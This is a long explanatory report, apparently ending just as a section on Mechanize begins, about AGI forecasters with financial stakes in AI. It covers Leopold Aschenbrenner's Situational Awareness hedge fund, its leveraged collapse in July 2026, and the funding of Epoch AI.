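# AGI forecasters who run investment funds or own shares in AI companies

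## How an AI forecaster can profit from AI progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it, and a small community of researchers and writers tries to predict when it will arrive. These forecasters call such a prediction a timeline. They also use the word for forecasts of other levels of AI, provided they state the level.

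Some of the best-known AGI forecasters also have a stake in AI, meaning a holding whose value depends on AI progress. This can be shares, options (the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price), fees from an investment fund, or a founder's part of a company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read forecast of AGI in 2024 and opened a hedge fund, a private investment fund that can borrow money and bet on prices falling as well as rising. Three former researchers at the forecasting institute Epoch AI founded Mechanize, a company whose customers are AI labs. How much readers should discount what these people write depends partly on what they stand to gain and when.

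### What the forecasters do and who reads them

Forecasters disagree about what would count as AGI, so careful ones define a narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tracks the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone, the date by which he thinks it as likely as not to have arrived, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Much of the change came from the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of coding task, in human working time, that the best models can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Over two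 years, the faster rate multiplies it by 64 instead of about 21.

Other forecasts are written as stories. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the coming years one period at a time, drawing on trends, wargames and comments from experts. Panels such as LEAP collect predictions from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

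The readers of these forecasts include people with money and power. Technology founders, investors, policymakers and national security officials passed around Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025). AI shares fell in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model. Graham Duncan, who invested in Aschenbrenner's fund and advises it, said that one large technology fund held on to its shares after an analyst said "Leopold says it's fine". JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's newsletter has more than 29,000 subscribers.

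People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI had their own reason to fund forecasting. The disaster they fear has not happened, so they have no past cases to plan from, but they can at least use a timeline to judge which projects could finish soon enough to matter. One major backer was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Tereick (2024), in *New Grantmaking Program*, announced forecasting as an official area of the foundation's giving, and Open Philanthropy has counted 31 forecasting grants totalling more than $44 million. It wanted, among other things, tournaments on questions that mattered to its other programmes and wider use of numerical forecasts for global catastrophic risks. In a February 2026 update to its *Request for Proposals* on AI and forecasting, the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving,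 announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund.

Trust in particular forecasters rests more on their records. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI the most and AI experts somewhat less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, for example, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. *AI 2027*, which many had thought extreme, was one of the most accurate forecasts Todd compared, with events moving at 70 to 90% of its pace. A reader who ignored everyone close to the industry would therefore have underestimated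 AI progress.

### What a conflict of interest is

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private gain could sway a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. The idea is most fully developed in medicine. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 National Academies text on doctors and medical researchers, distinguishes the primary interest that a profession exists to serve, such as a patient's health or sound research, from secondary interests such as income. A conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that the secondary interest will weigh too heavily in judgements about the primary one. A forecaster's primary interest is to tell readers, as accurately as possible, what is coming.

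The committee listed professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends as secondary interests alongside money. It explained that rules concentrate on money because outsiders can count it. A safety researcher who owns no shares but whose grants depend on donors being alarmed about AI also has a secondary interest.

People who are told they have a conflict of interest often take offence and reply that they should be judged by their motives or their work. The committee answered that telling someone they have a conflict describes their situation and does not accuse them of anything. Outsiders can seldom establish motives, and most people who rely on a judgement cannot check it, or can check it only after the damage is done. The difficulty of checking matters a good deal for AGI timelines, because governments and donors have to act on a forecast years before anyone can score it.

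The comparison with medicine is imperfect, though. Lawyers trace the term to fiduciary law, which covers people with a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. A forecaster who becomes a fund manager takes on a strict duty of this kind to the fund and its investors, but still owes none to people who read their essays online.

Conflict of interest is also easy to confuse with bias, dishonesty and hypocrisy, each of which needs separate evidence. Bias is a tendency in someone's judgement to err repeatedly in the same direction. The superforecasters in Todd's comparison were biased, with no obvious stake to explain it. Dishonesty means publishing a forecast one does not believe. Hypocrisy means acting against principles one urges on others, and a hypocrite's forecasts may still be accurate.

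A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that some people who fear existential risk (human extinction, or something comparably bad) think Aschenbrenner "sold out", which is a complaint about his principles. Another former OpenAI researcher said that either Aschenbrenner no longer thinks the risk is a big deal or he is "arguably being disingenuous", which is partly a complaint about his honesty. The fund's existence doesn't prove either charge, and Aschenbrenner would still have a conflict of interest if he refuted both.

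### Four kinds of stake

A fund manager earns fees, usually a yearly percentage of the assets plus a share of any profit. At the traditional rates of 2% and 20%, a $1 billion fund that gained 30% in a year would pay its manager about $80 million. The manager therefore earns more when the fund's holdings rise, when its short positions (bets that pay when a price falls) succeed, and when new investors add money. A famous forecast helps attract those investors. Faster AI progress makes the fund money only through changes in prices, which happen when investors change their minds. "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x," Aschenbrenner said in a podcast that Goldman quotes. By that reasoning, a fund can profit as soon as the market comes to expect AGI, long before it exists.

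The period that matters to a fund manager is months or quarters for listed shares, and shorter if the fund uses leverage, meaning it takes positions larger than its own capital. One bad month can ruin a manager whose forecast for 2030 is right. Shares in private companies tie money up for longer. In November 2026, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* put Aschenbrenner's fund at more than $10 billion, mostly in private investments, with an estimated $5 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic lists the fund among the significant investors in its Series H funding round.

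A forecaster who founds a company depends on its customers' spending. Mechanize sells training environments, simulated tasks with automatic grading, which AI labs use to train models by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score). Its founders' equity becomes more valuable as those labs buy more. The founders can turn it into cash by selling their shares in a takeover, a private sale or a stock-market listing, which usually takes years. They would not obviously gain from the earliest possible AGI, because labs would have little reason to buy programming tasks for a model that could already do all programming. A long stall in AI progress would hurt them too, by shrinking the labs' training budgets. They probably do best if progress is steady and the labs keep buying. The company's long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work, which is a much larger market, and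 a forecast that makes this sound achievable helps it raise money and hire.

Personal shareholdings are simpler than investment funds and much more common. The owner gains when a particular company's share price rises, which may have little to do with AI as a whole. An Anthropic shareholder could do well in a year without any technical progress if Anthropic took enough customers from OpenAI. Owners of listed shares can choose when to sell, but employees often cannot. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that many Anthropic employees must wait until spring 2027 to sell or give away most of their shares, so their gains depend on the price several months after the November 2026 listing. Early private investors wait longer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021 (EA Forum,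 *Anthropic*), five years before the listing. The size of a holding also matters, since few readers would think it worth declaring the AI shares that almost anyone with a pension owns through an index fund.

Finally, a forecaster can work for an organization that owns AI shares, or receive grants from one. The forecaster's salary doesn't follow the share price, but the budget that funds it does. Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit that gave away about $30 million in 2025, invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry. Much larger donations may follow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, $112 billion at the listing price, though Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the value of such gifts depends on the share price. The money arrives over years, as a foundation sells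 shares and spends the proceeds, but a grantee may see the effect at the next renewal.

Moving shares into a charity removes the owner's personal profit, but whatever the charity supports still has more money when the shares rise. Moskovitz and Tuna put their Anthropic stake, worth billions, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not gain personally from a sale. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes the *New York Times* report of this, in which Moskovitz also says that AI is moving too fast and that Anthropic should slow down.

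### What a stake might affect

The most obvious worry is that a financial stake could bias the forecast itself. Timelines depend on judgement calls, some of them large. In the same April 2026 update, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought necessary for an Automated Coder from three years of human work to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date about six months closer. There is no sign that money influenced the change. But motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they have a reason to want without noticing, would enter through choices like this one, and a reader could not detect it from a single update. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to the milestone. They added two other methods, one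 of which extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which investors also watch when they price the shares.

A forecaster with unbiased beliefs still decides what to publish, when, and under what title. The year in the title *AI 2027* was its authors' most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later, and in November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstanding. A fund manager has a stronger incentive to be selective, because an insight is most valuable before other investors share it, and the fund can gain from publishing it after buying. Readers could then get a lopsided picture even if every published sentence were true. Employment can also limit what a forecaster publishes. Kokotajlo had promised a sequel to a 2021 forecast, but he had less freedom to speculate in public while he worked at OpenAI, and the sequel, *AI 2027*, came out only after he had left.

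Policy advice depends on values and political judgements as well as on dates. Kokotajlo's group keeps its forecasts separate from its advice. *AI 2027* aimed at predictive accuracy and disclaimed any recommendation, whereas *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly recommended a plan for the American and Chinese governments to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) combined the two. It suggested a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody intervenes, then urged lobbying AI labs and the California government for a pause or a much slower pace within 6 to 12 months. Aschenbrenner also expected very rapid progress, but his essay warned of what America would lose by falling behind China. Because people with similar timelines can give nearly opposite advice, a financial stake could make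 policies that raise share prices seem wiser to a forecaster than they are, even if it doesn't change the forecaster's dates.

### Who holds what

| Person or body | Stake | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness (over $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion in Anthropic); had almost all his net worth in it in 2025 | Hedgeweek; Goldman |
| Carl Shulman, AI forecaster | Joined Situational Awareness as director of research | Goldman |
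| Founders of Mechanize | Founders' equity in a supplier of training environments to AI labs | Mechanize |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Personal investment in Mechanize | Mechanize |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Invested in Anthropic's Series A and Series B | EA Forum |
| Jonas Vollmer | Helped manage Macroscopic Ventures while chief operating officer of the AI Futures Project (early 2026) | AI Futures Project |
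| AI Futures Project | Lives on donations and grants, mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major donor | AI Futures Project |
| Jaan Tallinn | Led Anthropic's Series A | EA Forum |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Put an Anthropic stake now worth billions into a nonprofit in early 2025 | Jacobine |

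## From essay to hedge fund: Leopold Aschenbrenner and Situational Awareness

Of the people in that table, Leopold Aschenbrenner has most openly tied money to a forecast. His hedge fund has the same name as the essay in which he made the forecast, and before it opened, he announced that it would simply bet on AGI. The fund gained more than 1,000% in under two years, then lost two-thirds of its value in a month.

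### The dismissal and the essay

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated top of his class at 19. He worked for the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems far more intelligent than people.

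OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. By his account, as Goldman relays it, he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document on safety and security for feedback, which was normal at OpenAI at the time. He thought the real reason was an earlier memo warning that the company could not protect its secrets from foreign governments. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal. In *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked at OpenAI in the same period, told Son (2026) that the leadership seemed to have overreacted.

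Two months after his dismissal, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a 165-page online essay that extrapolates from trends in AI progress. He estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing roughly threefold a year and that better algorithms added a similar gain, so effective computing power grew about tenfold a year. He added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", or changes that turn a chatbot into an agent that can carry out work. In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, he reasoned, models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student, and the same trends would produce another jump of that size by 2027.

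Aschenbrenner's best-known claim was that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant models that could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. This is weaker than a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2027, though people often repeat it as one. He also predicted that models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. Once models could do AI research themselves, they might compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and superintelligence would follow by the end of the decade. He expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also expected American electricity production to grow by tens of percent before 2030, as companies put trillions of dollars into chips, data centres and power. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than the political ones.

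*Situational Awareness* was already partly an argument about share prices. Aschenbrenner complained in the introduction that analysts covering the chip designer Nvidia thought 2024 might be close to the peak. On his own page for the essay, he wrote that "virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI."

### A think tank inside a hedge fund

The company behind the fund was created in Delaware on 6 May 2024, after Aschenbrenner's dismissal and about a month before he published the essay, according to *Situational Awareness LP*, a history the blogger kiankyars (2026) reconstructed from public records. Goldman reports that some former colleagues suspected Aschenbrenner had laid the groundwork while still at OpenAI, which the Delaware date neither confirms nor rules out.

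In the essay's introduction, Aschenbrenner mentioned his old job at OpenAI but not his new firm. He was open about the firm elsewhere, naming its four anchor investors on his personal site, *For Our Posterity*. That same June, the news site Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), introduced him as the founder of an AGI investment firm.

The forecast seems to predate the fund. Aschenbrenner said in June 2024 that he had held similar views a year earlier, and a former OpenAI employee told Goldman that he had presented themes that later appeared in the essay at a company-wide meeting. The fund is therefore unlikely to have influenced his original timeline, though it could affect how he revises it.

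The four anchor investors were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Friedman's investing partner Daniel Gross. According to Son, the fund reportedly started with $225 million. By kiankyars's reconstruction, the main fund required at least $5 million per investor, made its first sale on 1 November 2024, and had raised about $1.76 billion from 93 investors by March 2026. Later reports also named the trading firm Jane Street and the founders of several investment firms as backers. Most of the backers, however, are rich individuals and family offices in the San Francisco Bay Area, which is unusual for a fund of this size, according to *断臂求生后重返投资* by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026).

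Carl Shulman has a larger role in the fund than his title, "director of research", suggests. He had spent years forecasting AI and studying its governance, and had once worked at Clarium Capital, Peter Thiel's hedge fund. According to the March 2026 regulatory filing that kiankyars examined, Shulman owns between 25% and 50% of the management company, which earns the fund's fees, and Aschenbrenner owns between 50% and 75%. Other filings list Shulman as co-portfolio manager, a role that gives him a say in what the fund buys.

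Technology investors usually back new companies through venture capital funds, which buy shares in private startups and hold them for years. Goldman reports that an investor in Aschenbrenner's hedge fund asked him why he had not started a venture capital fund instead. He replied that AGI would affect the world economy so much that he could profit from it fully only in the most liquid markets, where investors can buy and sell very large amounts quickly.

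He gave further reasons in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expected capital to matter a great deal in the decade after AGI, so he thought it was worth having some beforehand. He also wanted independence. He said most people who saw AGI coming worked at AI labs or in other positions where they could not speak freely. His firm would be a "brain trust" that could inform the public and advise important people. Patel recalled a description of Thiel's hedge fund as a think tank inside a hedge fund, and Aschenbrenner said he would try to build that.

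Under this plan, the same research supports the trades, the public statements and the private advice. Aschenbrenner's friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, sees this as a benefit because putting money behind a view makes it credible to people in finance. *chanamessinger's Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses concern that the fund would gain from faster AGI progress even at the expense of safety.

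### What the fund bought

Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to run short of what they need to train and run models, so the fund invested in companies that supply it. Much of what outsiders know about the fund's purchases comes from Form 13F, a quarterly US filing in which large investment managers list some of their holdings, mainly US-listed shares and options. The form omits short positions, private companies and most foreign shares.

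The first of these filings, for the end of 2024, lists holdings in six companies, worth $255 million in total. Three were electricity producers (Vistra, Talen and Constellation), two made power and cooling equipment, and one, Marvell, designed chips. During 2025 the fund added positions in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, makers of optical parts and memory, and several bitcoin miners. The miners could convert their sites, which already had large electricity connections, for AI. By the end of the year the fund's listed holdings came to $5.5 billion, and its largest positions included CoreWeave and Bloom Energy, which makes on-site power generators.

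The fund was keen on some chip companies but much more cautious about the most famous ones, so "long chips", the usual shorthand for its strategy, needs qualifying. It favored memory chips, through SK Hynix, Micron and Sandisk, and for most of 2025 it held large call options on Intel, which pay when the shares rise. At the end of September 2025 it also held put options, which pay when prices fall, on Nvidia, Broadcom and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The filing three months later no longer listed these puts. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) counts $8.46 billion in puts against nearly every major AI chip company, out of a reported $13.68 billion at the end of March 2026.

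Funds report options on Form 13F at the value of the shares they cover, which can be many times what the options cost, so the reported figure can overstate the size of a bet against AI hardware. Puts can also serve as insurance. A fund that owns data-centre and memory companies might buy puts on Nvidia so that it loses less if the whole sector falls. The filing does not show whether Aschenbrenner meant the puts as a bet or as insurance.

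Aschenbrenner's fund also shorted companies that he expected AI to hurt, chiefly software makers such as Adobe. In principle, these shorts reduce risk as well, because if share prices fall generally, gains on the shorts offset some of the losses elsewhere. But if investors move money out of AI infrastructure and into software, the fund loses on both its long and short positions.

The fund also bought stakes in private companies. The largest by far was in Anthropic. Others included Fluidstack, which builds and runs AI data centres, and the chip startup MatX.

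### The returns and the size of the fund

Most of the performance figures come from letters to investors or from people who knew their contents, and a few newspapers made them public. Barchart's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Surpasses $20 Billion* relays what the *Wall Street Journal* learned in June 2026. The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called* draws on a July letter seen by the *Financial Times*. Roytburg's *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (2026) uses the *Journal*'s account of the letter Aschenbrenner wrote after the losses.

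| Period | Reported return | Original report |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | +47% after fees | Goldman |
| January to May 2026 | about +270% after fees | *Wall Street Journal*, via Barchart |
| Launch to May 2026 | more than +1,000% after fees | *Wall Street Journal*, via Barchart |
| First half of 2026 | +439% | *Financial Times*, via The Next Web |
| July 2026 | −67% | *Wall Street Journal*, via Roytburg |
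| January to July 2026 | +80% | *Wall Street Journal*, via Roytburg |

The figures for 2026 are consistent. An investment of $100 at the start of January would have grown to $539 by the end of June, and a 67% loss would then have reduced it to $178, a gain of 78%, close to the reported 80%. The figures also imply that the fund rose about 46% in June alone, just before the collapse.

Investors' results depended heavily on when they joined. Someone who invested at the end of June lost two-thirds of their money within weeks. The July losses left Jane Street's stake flat for the year but still up since it first invested, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026).

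Reports of the fund's peak size range from $20 billion to $45 billion, partly because they measure different things. The *Journal*'s figure of more than $20 billion was for assets under management after the gains to May. June's 46% gain would have raised that to roughly $30 billion at the start of July. About $10 billion remained after July's 67% loss, which also implies a starting value of about $30 billion. The fund's capital (its assets minus its debts) was therefore probably near $30 billion at its height. Faber (2026), in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, called it a $24 billion fund on 30 July, probably using a slightly older or mid-month figure for its capital.

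The $45 billion most likely includes positions that the fund bought with borrowed money, but nobody has published a breakdown. Son, who reported the figure for CNBC, called it "assets". Roytburg calls it "capital", but it can hardly be that, because a 67% loss would have left about $15 billion.

### How the fund came apart in July 2026

Leverage increased the fund's gains and later almost caused it to fail. Suppose a fund has capital of 100 and borrows 300, so it holds positions worth 400. If prices fall by 15%, the positions are worth 340. The fund still owes 300, so it has 40 left and has lost 60% of its capital. An investor without debt would have lost 15% and could wait for prices to recover.

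The leveraged fund may not be able to wait. Its positions are now 8.5 times its capital, up from four times. The banks that lent the money will usually make a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. To get back to four times, the fund has to sell positions worth 180, more than half of its holdings, while prices are falling. Those sales can push prices down further and set off another margin call. A fall of 25% from the start would have used up all the capital.

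Reports of the fund's actual leverage vary. Stanciuc (2026) gives roughly four to one in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, and Son gives up to 400%. Roytburg, following the *Journal*, reports that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, which would make its positions four to five times its capital. These figures are hard to reconcile with $30 billion of capital and $45 billion of assets, a ratio of only 1.5. The higher figures may describe late July, when losses had shrunk the capital, or only the part of the portfolio that the banks financed.

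Share prices fell because investors had begun to doubt that the heavy spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. Semiconductor shares had their worst month since 2002. Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave, which were among the fund's largest disclosed holdings in March, all lost more than 35% in July, according to Faber. The fund's short positions in software also lost money, so they did not offset these losses. Rival traders worked out what Aschenbrenner owned and bet against it, expecting that he would have to sell.

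His fame may have made this easier. Many private investors studied his quarterly filings for ideas, and he had more than 250,000 followers on X, so many in the market knew roughly what he held.

In a letter of 24 July he admitted that the fund had "not been immune" to the fall, but called it one of the best opportunities to buy since early 2025. He invited clients to add money on 1 August. Five days later he was trying to sell whatever he could. Bloomberg reported that he offered stakes in private companies to the venture firms Sequoia and Greenoaks, including $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares. A spokesman told CNBC that reports of the fund offering its Anthropic stake for sale were "not accurate".

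Negotiations with two much larger hedge funds, Citadel and Millennium, went on past midnight. Before the market opened on 30 July, Citadel bought most of the listed portfolio for more than 10% below its market value, and Aschenbrenner used the cash to repay the banks. He wrote to investors that he no longer had any short positions or borrowing, that the fund would continue, and that he took full responsibility. He compared the episode to a bank run.

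In *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses*, Semafor compared the fund to Archegos, the investment firm whose concentrated, debt-financed bets failed in 2021. Aschenbrenner's lenders got their money back, unlike Archegos's lenders, who were left with the losses. Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July, partly because of its investment in the fund. It was the firm's first losing month in about a decade.

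In August the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, subpoenaed several large banks for information about the fund's trading. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, point out that such an inquiry does not mean the fund is the target, and that it may end without action. The fund promised to cooperate.

### What the collapse says about the forecast

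In 2024, Patel reminded Aschenbrenner that some investors had been right about the internet but lost money because their timing was wrong. Aschenbrenner replied that "not blowing up is task number one and two," and that the firm had to be able to survive a few bad calls, such as a year in which AI stagnated. In July 2026, a single month of falling prices nearly brought the firm down. The Decoder's article *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* attributes the failure to borrowing and notes that AI companies were still building the infrastructure he had predicted.

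Several of the shares, including SK Hynix, rose sharply the day after the sale, which supports that reading. In *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, Steve Sosnick (2026) attributed the rally to relief that a forced seller had left the market. If the fund's own selling, and other traders' expectation of it, caused part of the fall, then the price Citadel paid is weak evidence of what investors thought of AGI.

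A memory maker's share price depends not only on AI progress but also on interest rates, competition, how much its customers can borrow and what investors had already assumed. AI could reach every milestone in the essay while memory makers built too many factories and their shares fell. The July losses are weak evidence against the economic part of the thesis, because Aschenbrenner had expected AI revenue to grow fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment, and investors were starting to doubt that it would. We can learn almost nothing from the losses about whether models will be able to do an AI researcher's job in 2027.

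The earlier gains are equally weak evidence in his favour. Leverage inflated them, and some had little to do with AGI. The Intel options, for example, became valuable in the summer of 2025 after the US government and then Nvidia invested in the company. Admirers treated the returns as proof that he could predict the future. By that reasoning, the collapse in July would have proved them wrong.

The letter of 24 July is more useful for judging how a stake might affect what a forecaster tells people. Aschenbrenner was advising clients to buy when his fund badly needed cash, which is a plain conflict of interest. He may well have believed his own advice, since nearly all his money was in the fund. But that would not have protected a client who followed it, and clients could not see how close the banks were to forcing a sale.

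### Rebuilding since August

On 4 August the fund put $400 million into a company in which it had already invested $100 million in July. Several headlines described this as a return to the market within a week, although it was a private investment. Anthony Ha of TechCrunch, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, identified the company as Source Foundry, a startup founded by Stanford researchers who want to make chip manufacturing faster and cheaper. At that point there was no sign that investors were withdrawing money from the fund on a large scale.

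The fund resumed trading in listed shares in September. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, which relays a CNBC report, lists its holdings at the end of that month. The biggest by far was a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI. The fund also held shares worth between $11 million and $39 million in each of CleanSpark, IREN, Bitdeer and Fermi, and call options on Nebius, Sandisk, Bloom Energy and a fund of memory companies.

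The SharonAI stake was probably an older investment. The fund's filing for March already listed the company, and a company news item on Webull names Situational Awareness as one of two lead investors in SharonAI's $1.6 billion private financing, which closed before the collapse.

SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October, more than most of the fund's holdings had fallen in July. If the fund kept its whole stake, it lost about $255 million, or roughly 2.5% of its assets. Outsiders do not know whether it did, because the filing shows its holdings on a single day. This time the fund had no large bank loans, so a bad month for one company could not force it to sell the rest of its holdings.

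In November the *Financial Times* reported that Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch, informally called "Situational Awareness 2.0", with investors and banks. According to Hedgeweek's summary, the plan included borrowing again, four months after he had told investors that he had stopped, and possibly raising new money in 2027. Neither was final. JPMorgan had withdrawn its lending after the crisis, and he had been talking to other firms, including Jefferies, which had previously turned the fund down over concerns about its hedging. The fund's June filing listed eight employees, only four of them in investment roles. It had since grown to about 30 and was looking for a chief risk officer.

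### The Anthropic stake and Avital Balwit

After the sale to Citadel, the fund depended mainly on Anthropic. Its stake, estimated at $5 billion, was about half of the roughly $10 billion that remained. Before July, Aschenbrenner gained if investors became more optimistic about memory, data centres and electricity, but he now gains most if Anthropic does well.

Nobody has published a current value for the stake. The *Financial Times* was already using the $5 billion figure in July, so it may rest on a lower valuation than the one at which Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) put the shares about 45% above their offer price on 4 December, after they had briefly fallen below it. A stake worth $5 billion at the offer price would have been worth about $7.3 billion that day. The actual stake would have been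 worth more than that if the $5 billion reflects an older, lower valuation and the fund has not sold any shares.

Aschenbrenner also has a family tie to Anthropic. At the end of July 2026, Roytburg reported that Aschenbrenner was about to marry Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that weekend in Carmel, California. The two had met at the FTX Future Fund. Balwit has also published a forecast, writing in a June 2024 essay that the next five years might be the last in which she worked, because AGI might end employment as she knew it.

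A chief of staff to the head of an AI lab is likely to know about its revenue, computing contracts and unreleased models before the public does. That information would be valuable to a fund that owns Anthropic shares or trades shares in companies that supply AI labs. No report has accused Balwit of passing on such information or Aschenbrenner of using it. The concern is about their situation, in the sense the National Academies committee used the term.

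The couple have disclosed their relationship but have said little about how they handle it. A spokesperson for the fund confirmed to Goldman in 2025 that they were engaged, and Aschenbrenner thanked Balwit and Shulman for "formative discussions" in his 2024 essay. News coverage of the fund and the wedding does not describe any rule at Anthropic or Situational Awareness that keeps Balwit out of decisions affecting the fund, or Aschenbrenner out of trades involving Anthropic. Companies often keep such rules private, so they may exist. Neither organization answered Roytburg's request for comment.

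## From forecasting institute to automation startup: Epoch AI and Mechanize

Aschenbrenner bought shares in companies he thought AI would enrich, whereas the founders of Mechanize set out to sell directly to AI labs. They announced the company in April 2025, and sixteen months later one of them was working at Google DeepMind. The founders came from Epoch AI, an institute where donors worried about the risks of AI had paid for most of the research, which helps explain why the launch made some people so angry.

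### What Epoch AI publishes

Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine-learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. It became known for a 2022 paper on how fast the computing power used to train AI models had grown. That spring the volunteers set up a formal organization. Its seven founding members included Jaime Sevilla, who became its director, and Tamay Besiroglu. Epoch announced that it would forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

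Much of what Epoch publishes is data that other people use to make forecasts. It keeps databases of AI models, chips, data centres and investment, tests new models as they come out, and writes reports on questions such as whether developers can keep scaling up training until 2030. It also models AI's effect on the economy. Its best-known test, FrontierMath, is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. Sevilla has said that both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* rely heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagrees with the outlook of both.

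### Who paid for the research

*Epoch — General Support (2022)* records Epoch's first large grant, $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2022. The foundation filed it under "potential risks from advanced AI", separately from its forecasting programme. Epoch had 13 staff that year, and its report on 2022 named no other funding. In February 2023 Open Philanthropy added $188,558 for "worldview investigations" related to AI, and in April it gave $6.9 million for general support.

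Epoch AI's *Our Funding* dates a further $4.1 million grant to April 2024, but *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, published by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, dates it to February 2025. A $70,000 grant in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath brought Open Philanthropy's total before the month of the Mechanize launch to about $13.3 million.

That is roughly nine-tenths of the donations Epoch lists for the period. Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 towards a pilot for a new benchmark three months before Mechanize launched, and Carl Shulman gave $100,000 in 2023. Aschenbrenner and Shulman own the management company of Situational Awareness.

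Open Philanthropy's share of Epoch's total income was smaller, because Epoch also does commissioned work. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the British government among its early partners, and xAI and the investment firm Bridgewater among later ones. It doesn't publish what each paid.

Whether these donors were paying for AI safety depends on what they thought forecasts were for. In its grant descriptions, Open Philanthropy wrote that Epoch's research would help people understand the pace of AI progress and forecast its economic effects, but did not describe an attempt to slow AI down. In its report on 2022, Epoch went a little further and named better governance of the economic transition as a goal. A donor could reasonably have expected the research to help people who wanted caution, but Epoch had not promised that its staff would share that view or stay out of the AI business.

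### The launch of Mechanize

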